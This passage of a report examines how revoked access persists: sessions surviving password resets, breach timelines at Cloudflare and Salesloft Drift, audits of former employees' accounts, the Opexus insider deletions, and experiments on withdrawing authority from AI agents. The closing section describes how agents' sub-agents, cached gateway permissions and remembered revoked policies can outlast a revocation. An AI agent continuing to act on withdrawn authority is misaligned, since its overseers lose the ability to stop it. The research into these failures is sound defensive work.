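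The victim had no way to remove the hijacker at 71 of the 95 services (74.7%). Only ten services let users end their open sessions. At those ten, the victim could lock the hijacker out by ending the sessions there, changing the Facebook password and ending Facebook's sessions. At the other 14, at least one other remedy had some effect but did not always lock the hijacker out. At the travel site Kayak, the hijacker could still read part of the account whatever the victim did.

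NIST warns about this gap between a session at the identity provider and the sessions at the websites that rely on it. Each site gives the browser its own cookie at sign-in, so a new Facebook password doesn't affect the hijacker's access there until the hijacker needs a new cookie. Only five of the websites had sessions short enough for that to matter. Even at Facebook, the default choice after a password change left the hijacker's session open, but the researchers assumed a careful victim who chose to sign out everywhere.

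A victim would also have to repeat the remedies at every connected site, including any where the hijacker had opened an account in the victim's name. Ghasemisharif and colleagues therefore proposed a "single sign-off", in which the identity provider tells all connected sites to end the user's sessions.

*Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) describes a program that signed in to websites through Facebook, saved the cookies, withdrew each site's access in Facebook's settings, and then tried the old cookies every day for ten days. The program could determine whether the cookies still worked at 470 sites. Only 8 of those sites (1.7%) signed the user out because of the withdrawal, and 318 (67%) still accepted the old cookies ten days later.

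At another 60 sites, the cookies had stopped working because they had expired. The researchers could tell by comparing them with a second set of sign-ins for which they had revoked nothing. Judging from that second set, nearly half the sites still accepted a session after 40 days. Sites that used Facebook's software kit, which can check whether a permission is still valid, did no better than the rest.

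Not all of this is negligence, since a site could reasonably read the withdrawal as a request to stop sharing data with Facebook and assume that the user wants to stay signed in. But a victim who removes a site from the list in Facebook's settings probably believes that this ends the access.

### Resets at the service itself

A reset works better when the service that changes the password also holds the sessions. Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, tested this in cases where an attacker opens an account with the victim's email address before the victim joins the service. When the victim tries to sign up, the service replies that the account already exists. The victim assumes they forgot about it, resets the password and starts using the account. If the reset is complete, the attacker loses all access.

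The researchers started from the 150 most popular websites and could test 75 of them by hand. They skipped the others mostly because they were local versions of sites already tested, required something like a phone number in a particular country, or had no accounts. Whenever a service seemed to fail, they repeated the test with new accounts.

| What survived the reset | Services tested | Services where it survived |
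|---|---|---|
| An open session | 74 | 19 (26%) |
| A linked outside sign-in or second contact address | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| An unfinished request to change the account's email address | 72 | 11 (15%) |

At least 35 of the 75 services had one or more weaknesses, counting two kinds that don't depend on a reset. Sudhodanan and Paverd consider this a lower bound for the whole web, because the most popular sites can spend the most on preventing account hijacking. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have checked it on smaller sites.

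Old sessions survived at a quarter of these services, whereas in the 2018 study the victim had no remedy at three quarters of the services. The difference is due more to where the reset happens than to progress between 2018 and 2022. A service that changes a password itself has everything it needs to end the sessions. When Facebook changes the password, the other sites usually get no notice of it, so the delay at the sending stage lasts until the session expires.

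Sudhodanan and Paverd reported these weaknesses to the services in 2021 and gave them at least 90 days before publishing, so some services have presumably fixed them. The closest thing to a recent retest is *Lost & Found* (Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues, 2025), a conference presentation on account recovery at 22 popular websites that offer multifactor authentication. Every site had at least one weakness. The 15 kinds of weakness in the presentation include old sessions that continue after recovery, so the problem still existed in 2025, but the presentation doesn't give the number of sites with each kind.

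Rao and colleagues also found that some sites let users skip setting a new password after recovering an account, so a stolen password keeps working. They recommend that a site end all other sessions once a recovery succeeds, but not when someone requests one. Anyone can click "forgot password" for somebody else's account, so ending sessions on a request would let strangers sign people out.

### What a reset can leave behind

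A reset replaces one secret. Anything that works without that secret is unaffected unless the service also removes it.

| What can remain | Why a new password may not affect it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open session | The browser presents a session secret instead of the password | Signing out on all devices |
| App permission | The app has its own token | Removing the app's access |
| Recovery address or phone number | Whoever controls it can reset the password again | Deleting unfamiliar contact details |
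| Forwarding rule | The mail system sends the copies, so nobody has to sign in | Deleting the rule |
| API key | It works until somebody disables it | Deleting the key |

An intruder's recovery address is especially harmful because it can undo the reset. If the owner changes the password and deletes the address an hour later, the intruder can retake the account during that hour. A forwarding rule is an instruction that the mail system keeps carrying out, much like the message in a remote queue that Zhu and Wang describe. Because the rule isn't a credential, it may remain after every credential on the account is disabled.

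Turning on multifactor authentication doesn't necessarily end old sessions either. Paverd recommends it to users, but he says in Help Net Security's *Account pre-hijacking attacks possible on many online services* that the service must also end any session that began before it was turned on.

Services have a reason not to revoke all existing access on every reset. Most people who reset a password have just forgotten it, and they would be annoyed if their calendar stopped syncing and their backup program failed. The service can't tell whether a password was forgotten or stolen, but it could ask the user and offer to revoke more access if they suspect a theft.

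### Dwell time

Companies that discover an intruder often hire specialists to work out what happened, and the specialists' case files are the main source of data on how long intruders stay. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. The median dwell time worldwide was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for espionage cases. It was also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. (Once a company realizes whom it has hired, removing the worker's access is much like removing a dismissed employee's.)

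To calculate a dwell time, investigators count the days from the earliest sign of the intruder until the organization learned of the intrusion. They then take the median across all cases. If five intrusions lasted 1, 3, 14, 60 and 400 days before detection, the median is 14 days and the mean is 96. Among Mandiant's cases, intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor had an average dwell time of 393 days.

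Dwell time measures how long an intrusion goes undetected, not how long revocation takes, and it is an imperfect measure of how alert the defenders are. In 14% of cases, and in 44% of ransomware cases, the organization learned of the intrusion from the intruders. In those cases the intruders decided when the dwell time ended, so the median can fall because criminals demand their ransom sooner.

The rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects a change in the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes it largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Over the same year, the share of intrusions that organizations detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%, which suggests that detection may have improved.

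The figure is also biased because Mandiant sees only companies that found an intruder and decided they needed outside help. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. Sixty notice within two days and handle it themselves, thirty notice after three weeks and call Mandiant, and ten never notice. Mandiant's median would be three weeks, although most of the companies noticed within two days. Counting the ten that never notice would raise the average, but nobody has data on them.

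Missing records can make the calculated dwell time of a long intrusion too short. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so if an intruder arrived a year ago, the earliest surviving trace may be much more recent than the first access.

### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, which may steal data or install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so it no longer has to find a buyer.

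The second group may wait to use its access, so the damage may come after the 22 seconds have passed. But a company will rarely remove the first group's access before the second group has its own. Microsoft's early cutoff, among the fastest in common use, took longer than 22 seconds in many of ERNW's trials, even though a tester triggered it deliberately. Responders should therefore expect derived access from the start. Kutscher also describes intruders who exploit misconfigured certificate systems to create administrator accounts that password rotation doesn't affect.

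The figure covers only cases in which one group handed access to another. Such earlier break-ins began 30% of the ransomware cases and 10% of all intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

### Cloudflare after the Okta breach

Cloudflare, the delivery network whose former customers appeared in the study of stale certificates, has published unusually detailed accounts of two intrusions. The first began in autumn 2023, when an intruder got into the support system of Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and read files that customers had uploaded. Okta's support staff sometimes ask customers to upload recordings of their browser traffic, and these can contain session tokens.

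*How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the security company BeyondTrust warned Okta on 2 October, but an intruder still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October and used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket to enter Cloudflare's Okta system that day. Cloudflare noticed and shut the intruder out, and heard from Okta more than 24 hours later. CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* quotes Okta as saying it notified customers on 19 October and advised them to rotate credentials.

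The breach exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and the company meant to rotate all of them. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one access token and three service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. The intruder came back and used these four credentials, so Zaman and colleagues were wrong when they wrote at the time that Cloudflare had acted before the intruder could establish lasting access.

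| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects the first intrusion and shuts the intruder out |
| 14 November, 09:22 | The intruder starts trying the leftover credentials |
| 15 November, 16:28 | The intruder gets into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database |
| 16 November, 14:36 | The intruder creates a new account that looks like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 November, 14:18 | The intruder installs a remote-control program on the server |
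| 23 November, 16:00 | An automated alert reaches the security team |
| 23 November, 16:35 | Staff disable the service account the intruder was using |
| 23 November, 17:23 | Staff find and disable the account the intruder created |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 24 November, 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control program |

The second intrusion went unnoticed for nine days and seven hours. After the alert, staff disabled the first account in 35 minutes but needed almost 20 hours to remove everything the intruder had added. The intruder was still active 18 hours after losing the original service account. According to Prince and colleagues, the intruder had created a spare account a week earlier as a precaution against that loss. The spare account gave the intruder only another 48 minutes, but the remote-control program lasted much longer.

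Mandiant's method would give this intrusion a dwell time of about nine days. That figure leaves out the 27 days between 18 October and 14 November, when the stolen credentials worked but nobody was using them, and the 20 hours of cleanup.

Cloudflare missed four credentials among thousands, an error rate of roughly one in a thousand. The completeness calculation shows why an error rate that low still tends to leave at least one credential unrevoked. But the misses weren't independent, because Cloudflare skipped all four in the mistaken belief that nobody was using them. If it thought they were unused, it should have deleted them. Deleting an unused credential breaks nothing, and if a program does depend on it, the failure reveals the mistake.

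One of the four credentials gave access to an isolated AWS environment with no sensitive data. The other three gave access to Cloudflare's wiki, bug database and source code. The intruder opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, including tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder gathered 76 code repositories on the compromised server, and Cloudflare assumed they had been stolen. Other security controls kept the intruder from reaching the global network or customer data.

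Cloudflare's second, much broader cleanup occupied a large part of its technical staff from 27 November to 5 January. They rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. They also returned equipment from a new data center in Brazil to its manufacturers, although the intruder had tried and failed to get in there. The rotation that missed four credentials was the earlier one, in October, though accounts of the case sometimes confuse it with this one.

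The second cleanup didn't require anyone to judge which credentials mattered. An investigation by the security company CrowdStrike found no intruder activity that Cloudflare had missed. That is reassuring, but an investigation can only find activity that was logged, and Cloudflare had also been confident in October.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records and support tickets. Each connection gave Drift tokens for that company's data, so anyone who stole tokens from Drift could read records at many companies without breaking into any of them. These were ordinary OAuth tokens, and the product's AI apparently played no part in the theft.

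Mandiant found that the intruder had access to the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens, according to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

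Estimates of how many companies were affected differ widely. CyberScoop quotes Google as knowing of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true number is probably in between, because Google's count can include companies that lost no data, and companies have little incentive to confirm a breach.

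| Credentials | Theft or first known misuse | Discovery | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | By 19 August | 20 August |
| Drift's tokens for email | 9 August | 28 August | 28 August |
| Cloudflare API tokens in stolen support tickets | 17 August | 26–29 August | On discovery |

Revocation was quick in every row, and nearly all the delay was in noticing. Salesloft and Salesforce could act fast because all the tokens for Salesforce belonged to a single application, so they didn't have to find each company's tokens or wait for hundreds of customers to decide. But this also meant that Drift's connection to Salesforce stopped working for every customer, including those that had nothing stolen.

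The central revocation was complete only for Salesforce. On 26 August, Google's report still repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and told Drift's customers to treat every token they had ever stored in the product as potentially stolen. The email tokens had worked for eight days longer than the Salesforce tokens because the people in charge didn't yet know to revoke them.

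### One customer's timeline

The Drift breach also affected Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August at 22:14 UTC, spent several days working out how the data was organized, and on 17 August copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes. Cloudflare saw no further activity after that day. The central revocation on 20 August came three days too late to protect this data, so cutting the revocation time from an hour to a second would not have saved the tickets.

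The intruder's access ended before Cloudflare had noticed anything. Salesloft posted a notice on its website on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. Measured up to that notification, the dwell time at Cloudflare was about eleven days, although the stolen token had worked for only about eight of them. At Salesloft, where the same intruder had arrived by the end of March, the dwell time was at least 141 days. Both figures describe the same campaign, so a dwell time is hard to interpret without knowing whose system it refers to.

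After the notification, Cloudflare disabled the Drift connection. On 25 August it began a wider cleanup, in which it revoked the connection's remaining secrets, removed all of Salesloft's software, and began replacing the credentials of other services connected to Salesforce. It later reconnected those services with new secrets, which it now rotates weekly. It replaced credentials whether or not it had evidence that the intruder had them, so it avoided the kind of judgment it had got wrong in October 2023. Salesloft (2025) reports that it has also shortened sessions on its internal systems.

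Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste passwords or keys into their tickets, and Larsen and colleagues believe that the intruder mainly wanted to collect such credentials, including AWS keys. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable any credentials in the stolen tickets, and no central revocation could have done so.

Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the tickets and found 104 API tokens that it had issued. It rotated each token as soon as it was found, and saw no sign of misuse. For keys that other companies had issued, Cloudflare could only warn its customers, which it did on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Until then, customers who had not heard about the breach elsewhere could not begin checking what they had pasted into old tickets and deciding whether to revoke it.

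## Surveys, audits and court cases on former employees

When an employee leaves, the employer usually knows in advance whose access must end and when. Nobody has to detect an intruder first, so in principle access could always end on time. Surveys, audits and court cases all indicate that it often doesn't, but the surveys are much weaker evidence than the audits.

### What the surveys measured

Since 2014, surveys have put the share of former employees who keep or use old access at 40% to 89%. Security Magazine's *Ex-Employees Leaving with the Keys to Company Data* (2014) reports the 89% figure, from a survey by the cloud company Intermedia and Osterman Research. Beyond Identity's *Former Employees Admit to Using Continued Account Access to Harm Previous Employers* (2022) gives 83%. HRTech Edge's *40% of U.S. Workers Still Use Logins from Old Jobs* describes a survey by the website PasswordManager.com.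 The software company CloudEagle published its own figure in *48% of Former Employees Still Have SaaS Access Months After Leaving* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermedia and Osterman, 2014 | Former employees, number not given | Kept a valid login to a work application | 89% |
| Beyond Identity, 2022 | 903 employees in the US, UK and Ireland | Still had access to a former employer's "digital assets" | 83% |
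| PasswordManager.com, 2025 | 1,200 employed US adults | Used a login from an old job | 40% |
| CloudEagle, 2026 | 1,000 chief information and security officers | Former employees with access months after leaving | 48% |

Many people who still have a login never use it. In the 2014 survey, 89% had kept one, but only about half of all respondents had logged in after leaving. The 83% figure is broader because its digital assets included work materials on personal devices, which an employer can't remove by closing an account. In its own headline, Beyond Identity changed "still had access" to "continued accessing accounts". In the same survey, 56% of respondents said they had used their access to harm their former employer. That is hard to believe of the workforce in general and suggests that many respondents read the questions loosely or answered carelessly.

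PasswordManager.com asked former employees whether they had used old logins. Of those who had, 53% did so to avoid paying for a tool or service. In its earlier survey, from 2023, 47% of respondents had used old logins. CloudEagle surveyed executives instead of former employees and doesn't explain how it calculated a share of former employees from their answers. Those surveyed also said their IT departments couldn't see 60% of their companies' cloud and AI applications, so the executives couldn't have counted the accounts in those.

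Most of the sponsors also benefit from a high number. Beyond Identity sells sign-in products, CloudEagle sells software that removes departing employees' access, and Intermedia sold the cloud storage and single sign-on services that the report on its 2014 survey recommended. PasswordManager.com is a site about password security.

The three figures for actual use (about half, 47% and 40%) are fairly close, so roughly 40% to 50% of the people who answer such surveys have probably used an old login. The figures don't show what share of accounts employers fail to close. For example, if each employee leaves with 20 accounts and the employer independently misses each account with a probability of 2.5%, about 40% of leavers will keep at least one working account, even though the employer closes 97.5% of the accounts. People who have left several jobs have also had several chances to keep a login.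 None of the surveys measured how many days an employer took to close an account.

### What auditors found

Auditors can compare the date someone left with the date their access ended, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* summarizes the largest such comparison, at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). HSToday covers an audit of FEMA, the department's emergency agency, and MeriTalk (2026) covers one of the IRS, the tax agency. Two smaller audits are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) and the Virginia Auditor of Public Accounts' *Virginia Alcoholic Beverage Control Authority Report on Audit* (2025).

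| Organization | Access | Number checked | Late or not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Identity cards | 137,375 cardholders | 22% late, another 27% perhaps never revoked |
| FEMA | Accounts | Not stated | 75% |
| IRS | Work access from employees' own devices | 52 leavers | 23 (44%), until auditors raised it |
| FTC | Legal research and court records subscriptions | 16 accounts | 6 (38%), by 8–59 days |
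| Virginia liquor authority | System access | 25 leavers | 6 (24%), by 7–26 days |

DHS recommends revoking a card within 18 hours, while FEMA's auditors counted an account as late if it stayed active past the employee's last workday. The Intercept (2022) reports that some DHS cards, which open doors and give access to sensitive DHS networks, stayed active for months. The department disputed the exact numbers but admitted that it had not revoked thousands of cards when it should have.

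Federal News Network's *Troy Meyer, Assistant Inspector General for Audit, OIG, SBA* (2015) reports that the Small Business Administration had 73 active network accounts belonging to people who had left, although its rule was to close such accounts within 24 hours.

The audits suggest that organizations commonly miss the deadline for between a quarter and three quarters of leavers. That range probably overstates the problem for organizations in general, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble and have no finding to report when an agency closes everything on time. The smaller samples are also imprecise. If the 25 leavers in Virginia were a random sample, the true share of missed deadlines could plausibly be from 9% to 45%. The FTC's auditors picked 20 of that year's 134 leavers by judgment, and published no test of how quickly the agency closed network accounts.

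Agencies sometimes reject audit findings altogether. FedScoop reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs did so in 2026, after auditors wrote that it did not consistently disable former users' accounts. The department called the audit a snapshot in time. Such an audit can show that an account was open when it shouldn't have been, but not how long it had been open.

Removing a former employee's access late isn't always dangerous. The FTC's auditors found no security incident, and a forgotten subscription to the legal research service Westlaw mainly wastes money, about $1,204 a year.

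The same audit also gives a reason to distrust an organization's own records. FTC staff closed the task for returning office keys before the employee had returned them in 10 of 12 cases, and the task for returning identity cards too early in 9 of 20. They did this because another group used the task system to count current employees, and open departure tasks made the count wrong. Staff tracked the keys and cards in separate logs. Measuring the agency's speed from its task records would therefore have overstated it, much as an operator overstates speed by treating receipt of a revocation as its completion. The FTC has since stopped closing the tasks early.

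### Opexus

Court papers give an almost minute-by-minute account of a dismissal that went wrong. Opexus, a company in Washington, provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Its employees included the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company decided to fire them when it learned of their record. It did so in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which calls the company "Company-1", gives these approximate times:

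| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:50 | Opexus fires the brothers. Sohaib loses his remote connection and his Windows account |
| 16:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected |
| 16:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 16:58 | Muneeb deletes a DHS database |
| 16:59 | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases |
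| 17:52 | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 18:22–18:28 | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Opexus made the decision to fire the brothers, so it had nothing to detect before revoking their access. It cut off one brother at the moment of dismissal, but the other, Muneeb, kept his access for at least 62 minutes and deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. The indictment doesn't explain why he kept it. The simplest explanation is that nobody disabled his account, but somebody may have disabled it without ending a connection he already had open. A one-hour token issued just before he was fired would have stayed valid almost until the deletions ended.

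Closing the account on time would not have prevented everything. The 1,805 files were already on the laptop, so Muneeb could copy them without a network connection. Opexus would have had to lock the laptop remotely or take it from him before telling him he was fired. According to the indictment, he also took from the company's network about 5,400 usernames and passwords belonging to users of a government website that Opexus ran. He tried them on email, airline, hotel and bank accounts until December 2025. Opexus could reset the passwords on the website it ran, but not elsewhere.

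Other accounts of the case differ on when the deletions happened and whether both brothers kept their access. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) cites a Mandiant investigation that found Muneeb was already blocking users and deleting data during the meeting with human resources. That fits the indictment if the meeting continued for several minutes after the brothers heard they were fired. It would also mean that ending access right after such a meeting is too late. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* reports that the deletions took place over several hours, and the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* (2026) reports that both brothers kept their access. The indictment is more specific on both points and is probably more reliable.

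Opexus told CyberScoop that it had not handled the terminations appropriately and had since retrained its human resources staff, which suggests the mistake happened in the handover between human resources and the account administrators. Several agencies temporarily lost their systems for handling public records requests. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, and the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists his sentencing for 16 December. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms.

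### A former administrator's account in a state government

An outsider can misuse an account left open after an employee leaves, even if the former employee is honest. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, an advisory from February 2024, describes how an unknown intruder broke into a state government organization through a former administrator's account. The intruder probably found the password in publicly available data leaked from a separate breach. The password was enough to log in because the organization had not turned on multifactor authentication for the account.

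The intruder connected through the organization's remote access service, which made the traffic look ordinary. The old account still had access to two servers. One was a virtual copy of the former employee's workstation. The other held documents, and the intruder probably found another administrator's stored password there. That password gave administrative rights over the internal network and the organization's Microsoft cloud. The intruder then ran four searches of the central directory in 73 seconds, collecting details of users and computers, and later offered the results for sale.

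The organization learned of the intrusion only when somebody told it about the sale. It immediately disabled the former employee's account and took both servers offline. The other administrator's password would still have worked, so staff changed it and removed that account's administrative rights. The organization also reset every user's password, disabled unnecessary administrator accounts, and turned on multifactor authentication for the rest. CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved into the cloud systems, which held the sensitive data.

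Disabling one account when the employee left would have blocked this route. CISA's advisory establishes only that the organization did not disable it immediately, not how long it had stayed open after the employee left.

### Why accounts outlive jobs

An employee's access depends on records in several places. The personnel system holds the employment dates, the central directory holds the main account, and each separately managed application has its own list of users. Unless software passes changes from one to the next, somebody has to remember to update each one.

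Errors start in the personnel records. At the Virginia liquor authority, staff had entered 11 of 25 departure dates late, so anyone who relied on those records to close accounts would have closed them late. The DHS auditors blamed the lack of an adequate way to ensure that managers promptly told security officials when a cardholder left.

Contractors are harder to track than employees because they may leave when a contract ends, without resigning or being dismissed. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) is an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). According to The Washington Times (2024), the audit found that the IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, although the contracts of about 10% of them had ended. Thirteen of these people still had network access, and 12 had access to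 sensitive taxpayer files. The true numbers may be higher, because in nearly 300 cases the IRS couldn't find the identification number it used to track the person, so the auditors couldn't check what access remained.

Former employees' access to applications can outlast their network access. The Blaze quotes another TIGTA audit, which found that 279 people still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023, although the IRS had recorded them as separated and removed their network access. The IRS replied that removing network access reduces the risk. That is a fair point for a system that people can reach only from inside the network, but a much weaker one for a service like Westlaw, where anyone with a password can sign in from home.

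Shared passwords are harder to revoke than individual accounts because they don't belong to any one employee. If a sales team of six uses one login for a market data service and one of them leaves, closing that person's own accounts doesn't affect the login. Somebody has to change the password and give the new one to the other five, who have no reason to want the interruption. Among the people in the PasswordManager.com survey who used old logins, 60% said the password had never changed, and 28% got in with help from current employees. The 2014 survey report describes a split in responsibility, where IT runs email, human resources runs payroll, and department managers buy other applications. Sixty percent of its respondents had left a job without anyone asking for their cloud logins.

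Closing a person's account may not end their access if they could also use a powerful shared account. An audit reported by FedScoop found that all of the more than 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection had access to a highly privileged service account, which let them change other people's passwords and take over their accounts. An employee who expected to be fired could have taken over a colleague's account in advance. The audit also found that the agency failed to review and remove access properly when people left or changed jobs. People who change jobs are easy to miss because they still need an account, but not all of their old permissions.

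### What automatic removal does and doesn't fix

Software can read a departure date from the personnel system, disable the main account on that day, and trigger the closure of accounts in connected applications. This should shorten the delay, since closing an account is quick once someone orders it. When auditors told the IRS about the 23 former employees who could still use their own devices for work, the agency removed their access the next day. None of these audits compares the same organization before and after it automated the process, so it is unclear how much time automation saves.

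Since 2019, FEMA has required supervisors to use a dedicated system to schedule the removal of a departing person's access for their last workday. Auditors found that 75% of the leavers' accounts they examined stayed active past that day. The system can remove access on time only if a supervisor enters the date on time. If a supervisor reports a departure ten days late and staff then take three days to close the account by hand, automating the closure reduces the delay from thirteen days to ten. To get it close to zero, the employer has to make someone report departures promptly, for example by holding back the final paperwork until the date is in the system.

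Automation also covers only the applications connected to it. It misses tools a department bought with a credit card, shared passwords, passwords the leaver copied from a server, and programs the leaver set up under separate accounts, now including AI agents. TIGTA found that the IRS's existing procedures for removing people from its sensitive systems did not always work as intended.

Some organizations also disable any account that has gone unused for a set period, a rule that doesn't depend on personnel records. The NRC Office of Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* asks the US nuclear regulator to improve its controls so that network accounts are disabled after 90 days of inactivity. In December 2025, the agency answered that it had automated tools for this. Such a rule catches forgotten accounts, including ones like the state administrator's, unless an intruder finds the password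 in the first 90 days. But each sign-in restarts the count, so a former employee who signs in once a month keeps the account indefinitely. In the 2025 survey by PasswordManager.com, one in ten respondents had been using an old login for more than four years.

A fixed end date avoids this problem because a contractor's account closes with the contract unless a manager renews it, even if everyone forgets about it. A manager who forgets to renew it locks out somebody who is still working there, but that mistake is easier to catch than an account left open, because the person locked out will complain within the hour.

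## Experiments on withdrawing authority from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. A company can set an end date for an agent's access, as it can for a contractor's, but until then the agent may create new credentials and start new work every few seconds. In 2026 several research teams tested what happens when someone withdraws an agent's authority before that date. The tests were small, and in most of them the researchers built much of the system they were testing.

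### What an agent's authority consists of

Suppose a company uses an agent to organize a conference. The agent reaches the company's email, files and payment system through tool gateways, which enforce its permissions. Each gateway keeps its own copy of those permissions so that it doesn't have to query the issuer every time. The agent starts two sub-agents to look for a venue and a caterer, and gives them credentials derived from its own. It also puts 200 invitations in a mail queue and schedules a deposit for Friday. If the company revokes the agent's token on Wednesday and does nothing else, the gateways' copies, the sub-agents, the unsent invitations and the scheduled deposit can all remain in place.

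*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds saved instructions and changed settings to this list, because they can start new work after the agent has stopped. It recommends recording everything an agent starts or delegates where the agent can't alter the record. If the record has gaps, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

How much a revocation can prevent depends on how far each task has progressed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but doesn't affect what the agent has already copied. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service that carries it out can cancel it, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. For example, a company might be able to stop a pending deposit but not invitations that have already gone out. *Revoked but Still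 Authoritative* (2026) found that agents sometimes acted on revoked policies that remained in their memory.

Some tools have no proper credential to revoke. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 380 (92%) lacked OAuth, and most of the servers were open to anyone or relied on a fixed token.

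Revocation can take effect immediately when an agent has its own credential and must go through a single gateway. In a test reported in *Optional Traps* (2026), a single gateway refused all 58 requests that three agents made after losing their access, while other agents kept theirs.

### A revocation that arrived but wasn't enforced

With several gateways, the order has to reach all of them. Liu and colleagues number the six steps of their scheme C0 to C5:

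| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | A transmitter has put a signed message about it in a durable queue |
| C2 | The receiving side has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | A receiver has verified the message and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action through any gateway has taken effect during a set period |

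They call a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold for a list of gateways drawn up beforehand. C1 to C3 show only that the message is making progress.

The main experiment used 16 rented AWS machines. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran the identity provider Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent requests, and a program that created network faults. Each receiver had to pass revocations on to four gateways.

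The requests were based on 225 changes that agents had made to files and databases in the MCPMark benchmark. The researchers had kept only a label for each change, not its content, so each request just created one file or added one database row. They counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

In each round, the researchers opened a Keycloak session and logged out of it, and Keycloak sent both receivers a Shared Signals message about the logout. They then sent all 225 requests using the authority that had just ended. To create the fault, they blocked the second receiver's connections to its four gateways and left every other connection working.

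| Condition | Second receiver's record | Receipts from its gateways | Requests that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Network fault | Acknowledged and stored | 0 | 112 of 225 |
| Fault removed | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |

The numbers were the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of 16 machines. In the faulty rounds, Keycloak correctly recorded that it had delivered the message, but half the gateways still accepted the withdrawn authority.

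The researchers deliberately cut off four gateways, which handled 112 of the 225 requests, so 49.78% of the requests took effect. If the fault had cut off only one of these gateways, 28 requests (12%) would have taken effect. The percentage therefore depends on the experiment's layout and doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The sixty identical rounds show only that the result is repeatable.

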